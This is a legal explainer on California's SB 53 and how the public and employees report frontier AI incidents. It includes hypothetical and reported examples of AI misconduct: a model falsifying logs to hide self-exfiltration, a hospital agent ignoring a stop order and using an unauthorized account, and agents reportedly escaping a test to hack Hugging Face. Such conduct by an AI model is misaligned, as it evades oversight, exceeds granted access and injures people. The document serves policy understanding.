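# How the public and employees report frontier AI incidents to California

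## The law, the incidents it covers and the agencies that receive reports

SB 53 is a California law about the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025). The law relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and must notify the state of serious incidents. Anyone may also report an incident to Cal OES, and some of the developers' employees have legal protection when they report a danger to the state Attorney General, to federal authorities or to someone with authority inside the company.

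*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put these rules in two California codes. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, contains the developers' duties and the incident reporting system. The employee protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The bill also plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is unrelated to reporting.

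### Whom the law binds

Who has duties under SB 53 depends on two numbers, the first of which is the amount of computing power used to train a model. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so an older model can become a frontier model through further training. A person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer.

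A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send Cal OES summaries of certain risk assessments, and run an internal channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

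In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted itself among the companies the bill would govern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The analysis also includes an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which argued that a revenue test overlooks small companies with capable models and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The objection has less force for incident reporting, because a small company with a frontier model must still report. The law excludes developers whose models fall below the computing threshold.

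The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department can only recommend changes.

Nobody outside the developer can readily check whether a model meets the computing threshold. The transparency report that a developer must publish with each new frontier model has to give the release date, languages, intended uses and several other details, but not the amount of computing used in training.

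### Catastrophic risk and the four kinds of incident

The incident rules depend on the term "catastrophic risk", whose definition combines a scale of harm with a type of conduct. On scale, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. That harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

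- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

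People can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. There are four kinds, described here in plain words with a hypothetical example of each.

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Example: thieves copy the weights from a developer's servers and use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.
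2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Example: a model gives a group expert guidance on making a nerve agent, and the release of the agent seriously injures 60 people.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. Example: an AI agent that operates warehouse machinery carries on after its operators order it to stop, and a worker breaks an arm.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Example: during ordinary work inside the company, a model falsifies activity logs to hide that it is copying itself to outside servers.

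The harm required varies by kind of incident. Stolen weights or loss of control count if one person is injured, even slightly. Deception requires no injury, so it is the only kind that clearly covers a near miss. Purely financial damage counts only under the second kind of incident and, on the most natural reading, must exceed a billion dollars. Critics consider the bar too high, and the AI agent intrusions of 2026 tested that criticism.

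The Act does not define several important terms, including "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". A person who files a report therefore has to argue from the facts that an event qualifies. The reasons it qualifies are one of the four items the Legislature required on the reporting form.

The Labor Code chapter has its own, slightly wider version of the list. It refers to foundation models instead of frontier models, and it includes unauthorized access to weights that results only in property damage. This version helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not expand what a developer must report to Cal OES.

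### Who reports what, to whom and by when

Information reaches the authorities under SB 53 by five routes.

| Information | Who sends it | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Frontier developer (mandatory) | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer (mandatory) | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency | Within 24 hours |
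| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models | Large frontier developer (mandatory) | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing |
| Critical safety incident | Any member of the public (voluntary) | Cal OES | No deadline |
| Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Covered employee (voluntary) | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or a person with the relevant authority inside the company | No deadline |

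The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within that time. The law partly addresses this complaint by letting a developer file an amended report when it learns more. New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, allowed only 72 hours in the version that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared with SB 53.

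The 24-hour notice is meant to get help to people in danger. The appropriate authority depends on the incident, and the committee gave the example of a developer that detects that its model helped create a bioweapon. In the committee's reading, the notice does not replace the ordinary report, so a developer that alerts law enforcement must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

Internal use, the subject of the third row, means a company's own use of its models, often before public release. These summaries are assessments of what might happen, so Cal OES can receive them even if no incident ever occurs. The committee thought them particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

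Members of the public file through the same online portal as developers, but have no duty to report and no deadline. The last row applies to far fewer people, because a covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That row does not list Cal OES as a recipient, so an employee who wants this chapter's protection has to choose the recipient carefully.

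Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead. Because that standard need not require reports to California, the developer could satisfy SB 53 without sending its incident reports to the state. The process for reports from the public would not change.

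### How two agencies came to share the work

The two reporting channels emerged after Newsom vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill in September 2024. That bill, Wiener's SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025, and SB 53 took up several of its recommendations.

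The experts recommended adverse event reporting, which requires developers to report incidents and allows users to do so. They pointed to other fields, where governments learn of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses because people have somewhere to report them. They argued that pooling reports from developers and users would narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows, and would help both coordinate a response. The committee quoted their view that a hybrid of compulsory and voluntary reports "maximally grows the evidence base".

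The experts saw a gap in existing whistleblower law. Most protections cover employees who report a violation of the law. But a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without doing anything illegal, and an employee who reports it may have no protection. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of good-faith reports.

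The two recommendations support each other. A developer can report only what it has noticed and is willing to call an incident. Users may notice failures that the developer missed, and employees may know of shortcuts that have not yet caused a failure.

SB 53 took up both ideas, but the version that the Assembly considered in the summer of 2025 differed considerably from the one that Newsom signed. In an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill that put the Attorney General in charge of incident reports from developers and the public, employee reports, and future changes to the definition of a covered developer. These are the main differences for reporting.

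| Point | Bill before the July hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Any case | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
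| Scale of a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or over one billion dollars, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or over one billion dollars, from a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Protection for people who report | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |

Apart from the lower casualty figure, the changes to the incident definitions narrow what people can report. The change on cyberattacks may matter as much as any other. Under the July wording, a model that assisted a human hacker had one of the listed dangerous capabilities, but the final wording requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

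At the July hearing, the committee's staff had questioned whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Their answer at the time was to add the 24-hour notice to law enforcement and keep sending ordinary reports to the Attorney General. Staff also worried that only the Attorney General would see incident reports, and Wiener agreed to amendments that let the office share them with other parts of government and required an annual anonymized summary.

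The transfer to Cal OES came with the amendments of 5 September. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the transfer without explaining it, as does *SB 53* (2025), a summary that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote for senators before their final vote. The summary includes two facts that may be relevant. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff positions and outside consultants, and said it could carry out the bill only with new funding. Cal OES already housed the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. Cost and a better fit with emergency response are both plausible motives for the transfer.

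Parts of the Senate document still describe the older arrangement, in which developers report to the Attorney General. It helps to check which version of SB 53 a 2025 summary describes.

This division makes enforcement harder because developers report incidents to Cal OES, which cannot impose penalties, rather than to the Attorney General, who can seek them. Cal OES may forward reports to appropriate state agencies, including the Attorney General, but the law does not require it to.

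Contractors lost their protection in the same round of changes. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the whistleblower provisions were rewritten between 2 and 5 September. The committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", which is the closest the legislative documents come to giving an official reason. The trade groups had objected to whistleblower rules for a single industry because they believed existing California law already covered reports about AI safety.

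When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that the sponsors had looked for a balance. His account explains why companies wanted fewer people to qualify for protection, but it does not establish who asked for contractors to be removed.

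The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported that the experts had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees. Before the vote, the committee told members that under the new chapter, the narrower text would not protect outside auditors or the red-teamers whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their models by attacking them.

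## How a member of the public files an incident report

The contractors and outside auditors whom SB 53's employee chapter leaves out should still be able to use the incident portal, as should customers and people harmed by an AI model. The Act sets no penalty for a member of the public whose report doesn't qualify. Filing still takes some preparation, because the reporter has to explain why the event meets the legal definition.

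### Before opening the portal

Anyone who sees a person in danger should call 911 first, because the portal is not an emergency line. Cal OES has no deadline for reading a report from the public and may decide not to review it.

The person filing next decides whether the event fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. For most events, the quickest way to narrow these down is to check whether anyone was physically injured. If someone was, the most likely kinds are loss of control and stolen or altered model weights. If no one was, the event qualifies only if the model deceived its developer or the event caused a billion-dollar loss.

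A loss of control that injures one person is enough to report, though news coverage can make the list of reportable incidents look shorter. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, told readers that the public could report "catastrophic risk incidents", a phrase that suggests mass casualties.

The event must also involve a frontier model, which an outsider can seldom confirm. The best place to look is the model's transparency report, which may be part of a longer system card or model card. If that document mentions SB 53, the developer probably regards the model as covered. Many companies build AI products on someone else's model, so a customer may need to ask the vendor which model it used. The Act does not require a member of the public to prove that a frontier model was involved. A reporter who cannot confirm it can write that the product appears to use one and give the reasons.

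The transparency report must also include a way for people to contact the developer. The developer's 15-day deadline starts when it discovers the incident, so a dated message describing the event would make it harder for the developer to argue later that it did not know. A reporter who does not want the developer to learn their name may prefer not to contact it.

The Act does not require the public to submit evidence either, but a report with specific facts is easier to assess. The most useful records are these:

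- the times at which the event began and ended, and when someone first noticed it;
- the name and version of the product and the model, from a contract, invoice or settings page;
- logs, screenshots and messages that show what people told the model to do and what it did, including any order to stop;
- records of the injury or loss, and the names of people who saw what happened.

Logs are the first thing to save, because many computer systems overwrite them after a few days or weeks. It also helps to note which details the person filing observed and which are guesses.

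### The portal and the four required items

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, has a link labelled as a secure TFAIA portal and a QR code that visitors can scan instead. A member of the public uses the option for reporting critical safety incidents. The other option, for periodic summaries of risk assessments from internal use, is only for large frontier developers. The page describes both kinds of submission as reports "required under" the Act, but that requirement applies to developers.

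People can easily end up at the wrong form. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page looks similar and has its own form, which the department used to collect opinions on the law's definitions. The department reviews only input received before 1 June 2026. Someone who described an incident there would reach the wrong agency, and the department's privacy notice allows it to publish the response with their name. The page directs people with an incident to the Cybersecurity Integration Center.

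The Cal OES page does not list the questions on the form. The California Legislature requires the reporting mechanism to include four items, and Cal OES can add others, such as contact details. It is sensible to write answers for the four required items in a separate document before opening the portal.

| Required item | What to write | What an outsider can usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | When the event happened and, if later, when someone noticed it | Clear for an outage or injury, less so for a hidden intrusion |
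| Reasons the incident qualifies | The kind of incident, then the facts that match each part of its definition | The harm, but seldom what happened inside the developer |
| Short and plain statement | What happened, in order, and who or what it affected | Most of it |
| Whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model | Yes, no or unknown, with a reason | Seldom known unless the developer has disclosed it |

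The question about internal use most likely refers to a developer's use of its own models, as the phrase does elsewhere in the Act. A customer who used a product available on the open market can therefore normally answer no, though a hospital that runs such a product inside its own building might misread the question and answer yes.

The victim of an intrusion is in a harder position. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI said the agents had exploited a software flaw in an internal test to reach the internet. A victim may be able to tell from its own records that someone broke in, but not that the intruder was a model being tested by its developer. The accurate answer is then "unknown". If the form offers only yes and no, the victim can explain the doubt in the plain statement.

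The last step is to keep a copy of the report. The Act does not require Cal OES to send a receipt, and because incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, the reporter may not be able to get the text back through a records request. The reporter should save the answers before submitting them, then save any confirmation page or number with the date and time. The copy is also useful if new facts emerge. The Act allows developers to amend their reports but has no matching provision for the public. However, nothing in it prevents a member of the public from filing a second report that gives the date of the first and explains what has changed.

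### A hospital outage that injures two patients

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent from a software vendor to maintain its computer systems. One night the agent starts restarting the servers that hold the medication records. A technician orders it to stop and cancels its password, but the agent continues through another account that nobody gave it. For almost four hours, staff cannot see the records. A nurse gives a patient a second dose of a blood thinner, not knowing that a colleague has already given the first, and the patient bleeds internally. Another patient has a severe reaction to a drug because the allergy warning was in the unavailable records. The vendor tells the hospital administrator that the agent runs on a frontier model.

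The administrator's best argument is that this was a loss of control of a frontier model that caused bodily injury. The injuries to two patients are enough to meet the bodily injury requirement.

The case for a loss of control depends mostly on the fact that, after the technician intervened, the agent ignored an order to stop and used access that the hospital had not given it. The case would be weak if a technician had mistakenly told the agent to restart the servers, because the agent would have been following instructions. It would also be weak if a hacker had been directing the agent, because a person would have been in control of it.

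The developer could object that it never lost control of the model, since it could have switched the model off even after the hospital lost control of the agent. The Act does not specify whose control matters. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user", which supports counting the hospital's loss of control. The definition of a loss-of-control incident lacks those words, so Cal OES could read it more narrowly.

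The developer could also blame the injuries on the nurses or on the hospital's lack of backup records. The Act requires the loss of control to cause the injury, but it does not state that it must be the only cause. The administrator should therefore show each link between the agent's actions and the patients' injuries. Because of these two disputes and any doubt about the model's size, the event may qualify but is not certain to.

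For the date, the administrator would enter 9 November 2026. For internal use, the answer would be no, because the hospital was using a commercial product. The reasons could read:

> We are reporting a loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. The agent continued after we ordered it to stop and used an account we had not given it. The resulting outage hid medication records from staff and led to injuries to two patients. The vendor told us the agent runs on a frontier model.

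The plain statement could read:

> At 2:10 a.m. on 9 November 2026, an AI agent that maintains our hospital's computer systems began repeatedly restarting the servers that hold our medication records. At 2:25 a.m. a technician ordered the agent to stop and cancelled its password, but it continued through a second account that we had not given it. We stopped it at 5:55 a.m. by disconnecting the servers from the network. While the records were unavailable, one patient received a second dose of a blood thinner and bled internally. Another received a drug she was allergic to and had a severe reaction. Both are recovering. The vendor told us in writing that the agent runs on [name of model], made by [name of developer]. We do not know how the agent got into the second account. We have kept the system logs and can provide them.

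The statement omits the patients' names, which Cal OES does not need in order to understand the event. It also leaves out any guesses about the agent's motives.

A report to Cal OES does not replace the hospital's other reports, because SB 53's duties add to those in other laws. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Welcome to CalHEART*, healthcare facilities use a separate online tool, CalHEART, to report adverse events and breaches of medical information. The California Hospital Association tells its members that they must report an adverse event to the department within 24 hours if it is an ongoing urgent threat to patients, staff or visitors. The administrator may therefore have to use CalHEART well before the report to Cal OES is ready.

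### A data theft that injures nobody

Now suppose an online retailer discovers an intruder in its network. The speed and pattern of the commands suggest an AI agent working without human direction. The agent has copied the records of 40,000 customers, and the retailer estimates its losses at $3 million. Nobody is hurt. The table compares the two cases.

| Kind of incident | Hospital outage | Data theft |
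|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury | No sign that anyone touched the weights | No: the agent took customer records, and nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic risk that causes harm | No: two people injured, when the law requires more than 50 | No: $3 million lost, when the law requires more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Possibly | No: nobody was hurt |
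| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No evidence | Unlikely, but the retailer cannot rule it out |

The retailer's case has some features of a catastrophic risk, because the agent seems to have carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. The Act also counts intangible property, so the retailer could argue that stolen data is a loss of property. But its losses would have to be more than 300 times larger to reach the threshold.

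The theft probably does not qualify, though it might if the model deceived its developer. Deceiving the retailer's security staff would not count, and in most cases only the developer would have evidence that it had been deceived.

Cal OES has taken a similar view of a real intrusion, the hack of Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A Cal OES spokesperson also told the news site that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both statements were about what developers must report, but the same definition applies to reports from the public.

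The retailer can still file a report. It should say that it has no evidence of injury or of a billion-dollar loss, and that it does not know whether the model deceived its developer. The report might become useful if the developer later disclosed more. The retailer should not wait for Cal OES before going to the police or meeting any duty to notify its customers.

A future version of the law might cover this theft. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including hacks like that summer's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, include broader incident reporting. CalMatters'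 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the experts behind them wanted to cut developers' reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither the order nor the recommendations change the law by themselves, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, so anyone who files after that date should check the current definition first.

### What the law leaves open for public reporters

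The Act does not define "member of the public". It does not require the reporter to live in California or the incident to happen there. It also does not say whether a company or hospital can file in its own name, or whether only a person who works there can. The Act's wording suggests that organizations can file. The California Legislature used "natural person" elsewhere in the Act when it meant a human being, and it instructed that the law "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A hospital administrator who wants to avoid the question can file as an individual and name the hospital in the statement. People who work for a frontier developer should be more careful, because a report through the portal may not protect them under the employee chapter.

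The Act does not specify whether a member of the public can report anonymously. The reporter's name is not among the four required items, so anonymous reports may be possible, but no provision guarantees that Cal OES will accept them. The Act does expressly guarantee anonymity for covered employees who use a large developer's internal reporting channel.

Cal OES promises on its page that members of the public can "confidentially submit" an incident report. Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity because the agency may know who the reporter is, but it agrees to protect the information. The promise goes further than the statute, which uses "confidentially" only for the risk summaries that large developers submit. Cal OES must limit access to reports about internal use to staff who need the information, but that rule doesn't cover a hospital's incident report about a commercial product.

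Cal OES may also share incident reports with other parts of government. When it does, it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the Act does not list the reporter's identity as a consideration. The Attorney General must leave anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality out of the annual summary of employee reports. The Cal OES summary must be anonymized, but the Act contains no equivalent instruction to protect members of the public in it.

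A reporter worried about exposure should therefore look for a privacy notice on the form before entering a name. It also helps to leave identifying details out of the plain statement, since other agencies may eventually read it. Someone who would be in serious trouble if named should not treat the word "confidentially" on a web page as a legal guarantee, and may want to consult a lawyer before filing.

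The Act also does not require Cal OES to acknowledge a public report, ask follow-up questions or tell the reporter what it decided, so the hospital administrator might never learn whether anyone read the report. The annual summary is unlikely to help because it will combine incidents and remove identifying details. By contrast, a covered employee who uses a large developer's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation.

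The European Union offers more feedback than California but divides reporters into two groups. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to track their report and answer questions. Anyone else can use the *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which assigns each complaint a reference number but requires complainants to give their identity and contact details. It also excludes complaints about the AI Act's main duties for providers of general-purpose models. California lets any member of the public report an incident involving a frontier model but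 does not guarantee anonymity or a reply.

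## Where an employee can report and which reports are protected

People who work for a frontier developer can use the incident portal like anyone else, but SB 53's own employee protections do not cover a report to Cal OES. Labor Code section 1107.1(a) forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a covered employee who takes certain information to one of four recipients:

- the Attorney General;
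- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee, such as a manager;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The omission of Cal OES looks like a side effect of the September 2025 amendments. The California Legislature moved incident reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES but did not add the agency to the Labor Code list. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the same four recipients and does not mention the gap.

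The Act allows "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" to pass covered employees' reports to other parts of government, which suggests that Cal OES might hold some. But the same sentence also covers incident reports, which Cal OES certainly holds, and only the Attorney General has to summarize employee reports each year. A court might read the list of protected recipients broadly enough to include Cal OES, but an employee would be taking a risk by counting on it.

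An employee who reports to Cal OES therefore has to rely on an older and more general law, section 1102.5.

### What section 1102.5 adds

Under *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to "a government or law enforcement agency". To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. Cal OES is a government agency, so it qualifies as a recipient.

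The section applies in every industry. It protects people whose job includes reporting problems, and people whose employer suspects they have reported or plan to. SB 53 leaves these rights intact and confirms that employees outside its definition of "covered employee" can use them to report violations of the Act. The latest amendment listed in the California Labor Code's *§ 1102.5* (2026) took effect in January 2024, before SB 53 existed.

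Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations, but a dangerous event may not involve one. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, writes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that employees can use section 1102.5 to report a violation to Cal OES, but not to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model, or building one that deceives its staff, if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer must also be truthful about catastrophic risk and, if it is large, follow its own published framework. The law does not forbid the events themselves, so a company could comply with all of these requirements and still have a critical safety incident.

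Suppose a safety evaluator discovers on 1 June that a model has falsified its activity logs during ordinary work to hide an attempt to copy itself to outside servers. She tells her manager the same day, so the developer has until 16 June to report to Cal OES. On 4 June she files her own report through the Cal OES portal. The developer has not missed its deadline and, as far as she knows, has followed its framework. Her report describes an incident but no violation, so section 1102.5 may not protect her. Section 1107.1(a) does not protect her because she reported to Cal OES. It could have protected her if she had sent the same report to the Attorney General and had reasonable cause to believe the danger was serious enough.

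By 17 June her position may be stronger. If her manager has told her that the company will not report the incident, she has reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the Act, and section 1102.5 protects her when she tells Cal OES. In LawAI's reading, an employee who can report the company's failure to report an incident can also report the incident itself.

But she may not know whether the company has filed, because its report is confidential and no rule requires it to tell its staff. LawAI argues that developers have a reason to tell them anyway, since employees who know that a report exists are less likely to tell the Attorney General that none was filed.

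The table shows how a covered employee's protection depends on both the subject of the report and its recipient.

| What the covered employee reports | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with no suspected violation | SB 53 | No protection under either law |
| Suspected violation of the Act, such as a failure to report an incident | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
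| Suspected violation of another law | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Smaller danger, with no suspected violation | No protection under either law | No protection under either law |

SB 53 created new legal duties for AI developers, so section 1102.5 now covers more reports. A large developer breaks state law if it ignores its own published framework, as does any frontier developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. An employee who can identify the broken promise or false statement has a violation to report. Naming the violation in the report would help, although section 1102.5 does not require it.

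The suspected violation can be of a law other than SB 53. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The suit followed attacks by the company's agents, including the hack of Hugging Face that Cal OES had judged below the reporting threshold. An event that is not a critical safety incident can therefore still give an employee grounds to suspect a violation of another law. The allegations are not a court ruling, but they would help an employee argue that a similar suspicion was reasonable.

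Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employer rules that protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, and for an employer's action against an employee who violates that confidentiality. A developer could argue that training methods or model designs are trade secrets. Section 1107.1(a) has no such exception, which is another reason for a covered employee to prefer reporting to the Attorney General. Someone who does write to Cal OES can reduce the risk by describing the event and leaving out technical details the agency does not need.

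### Who is a covered employee

The Labor Code defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The person must work for a frontier developer, so the chapter does not cover someone who does the same work for a company without a frontier model.

A safety evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities is clearly covered. Other cases depend on the meaning of "responsible". The narrow reading that LawAI describes might include only a developer's safety team, or only the team members who deal with catastrophic risk, while the broad reading could include a large share of the staff. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

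The Labor Code's wider list of critical safety incidents supports the broad reading. It includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, so an information security engineer who protects the weights is, in that sense, responsible for addressing the risk of an incident. The list also covers foundation models below the frontier, so an employee who tests a frontier developer's smaller models could be a covered employee and could report a catastrophic risk from one of them.

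The developer, however, only has to report what is on the narrower list. An employee who confused the two lists could wrongly accuse the developer of failing to report, and would then have to show that the mistake was reasonable.

A frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A personal notice is good evidence that the developer considers the recipient covered, so a copy is worth keeping. An employee who doesn't receive one may still be covered, because the developer may have chosen to display a workplace notice instead.

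### The danger or violation that the employee must believe in

Section 1107.1(a) protects reports of a violation of the Act, or of a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee who reports to an outside authority or a superior must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a violation or danger. The employee can be wrong, but needs facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief.

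The danger test is the harder one. The employee must first connect the problem to a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. An evaluator who finds that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and learns that the company will release it unchanged, has a strong case. LawAI identifies several serious dangers that fall outside the test:

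- a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths;
- a model that could cause hundreds of deaths, but at different times and in different ways;
- a large cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's instructions.

A report about purely financial harm may not be protected. A cyberattack that destroyed two billion dollars' worth of data without hurting anyone could be a catastrophic risk, but a report of danger is protected only if the danger is to "public health or safety". A covered employee who foresaw such an attack would be safer reporting a violation, if there was one.

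LawAI also notes that the chapter does not protect a warning about an ordinary critical safety incident that has not yet happened. For example, an evaluator may think that a customer's warehouse robots may injure a worker because the model that runs them sometimes fails to follow stop commands. If a worker is hurt, the event may be reportable to Cal OES. A warning beforehand does not concern a catastrophic risk and may not concern a violation. The evaluator would have more protection if the warehouse belonged to the employer. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, includes reports of unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace among protected reports.

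In a separate commentary, LawAI quotes other whistleblower laws, and the quoted passages set no such casualty figure. Federal employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois protects employees who have a good-faith belief in a similar danger, and a federal railroad law protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions.

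The large developers' anonymous internal channel also has a lower standard. A covered employee may use it on the basis of a good-faith belief, which means an honest one, even if the evidence is thin. But the ban on retaliation in section 1107.1(a) requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished them. It is safer for anyone acting on a hunch to write down the facts behind it before using even the internal channel.

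### The Attorney General's hotline

The Attorney General is usually the best choice for a covered employee who wants to report outside the company, because section 1107.1(a) protects reports to the Attorney General on both subjects. SB 53 expressly allows covered employees to use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The California Labor Commissioner's Office lists the number as 1-800-952-5225.

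Under California Labor Code *§ 1102.7*, the hotline takes calls from anyone with information about possible violations of statutes, rules or regulations, or about a company's breach of its duties to shareholders, investors or employees. Contractors and former employees can therefore call it, although the right to call does not in itself protect them from retaliation. SB 53 also lets covered employees use the hotline to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

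The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority, which could be Cal OES, for review and possible investigation. So a covered employee who wants Cal OES to know about an incident can ask the Attorney General's office to pass the information on, and keep the protection that a direct report to Cal OES might lack.

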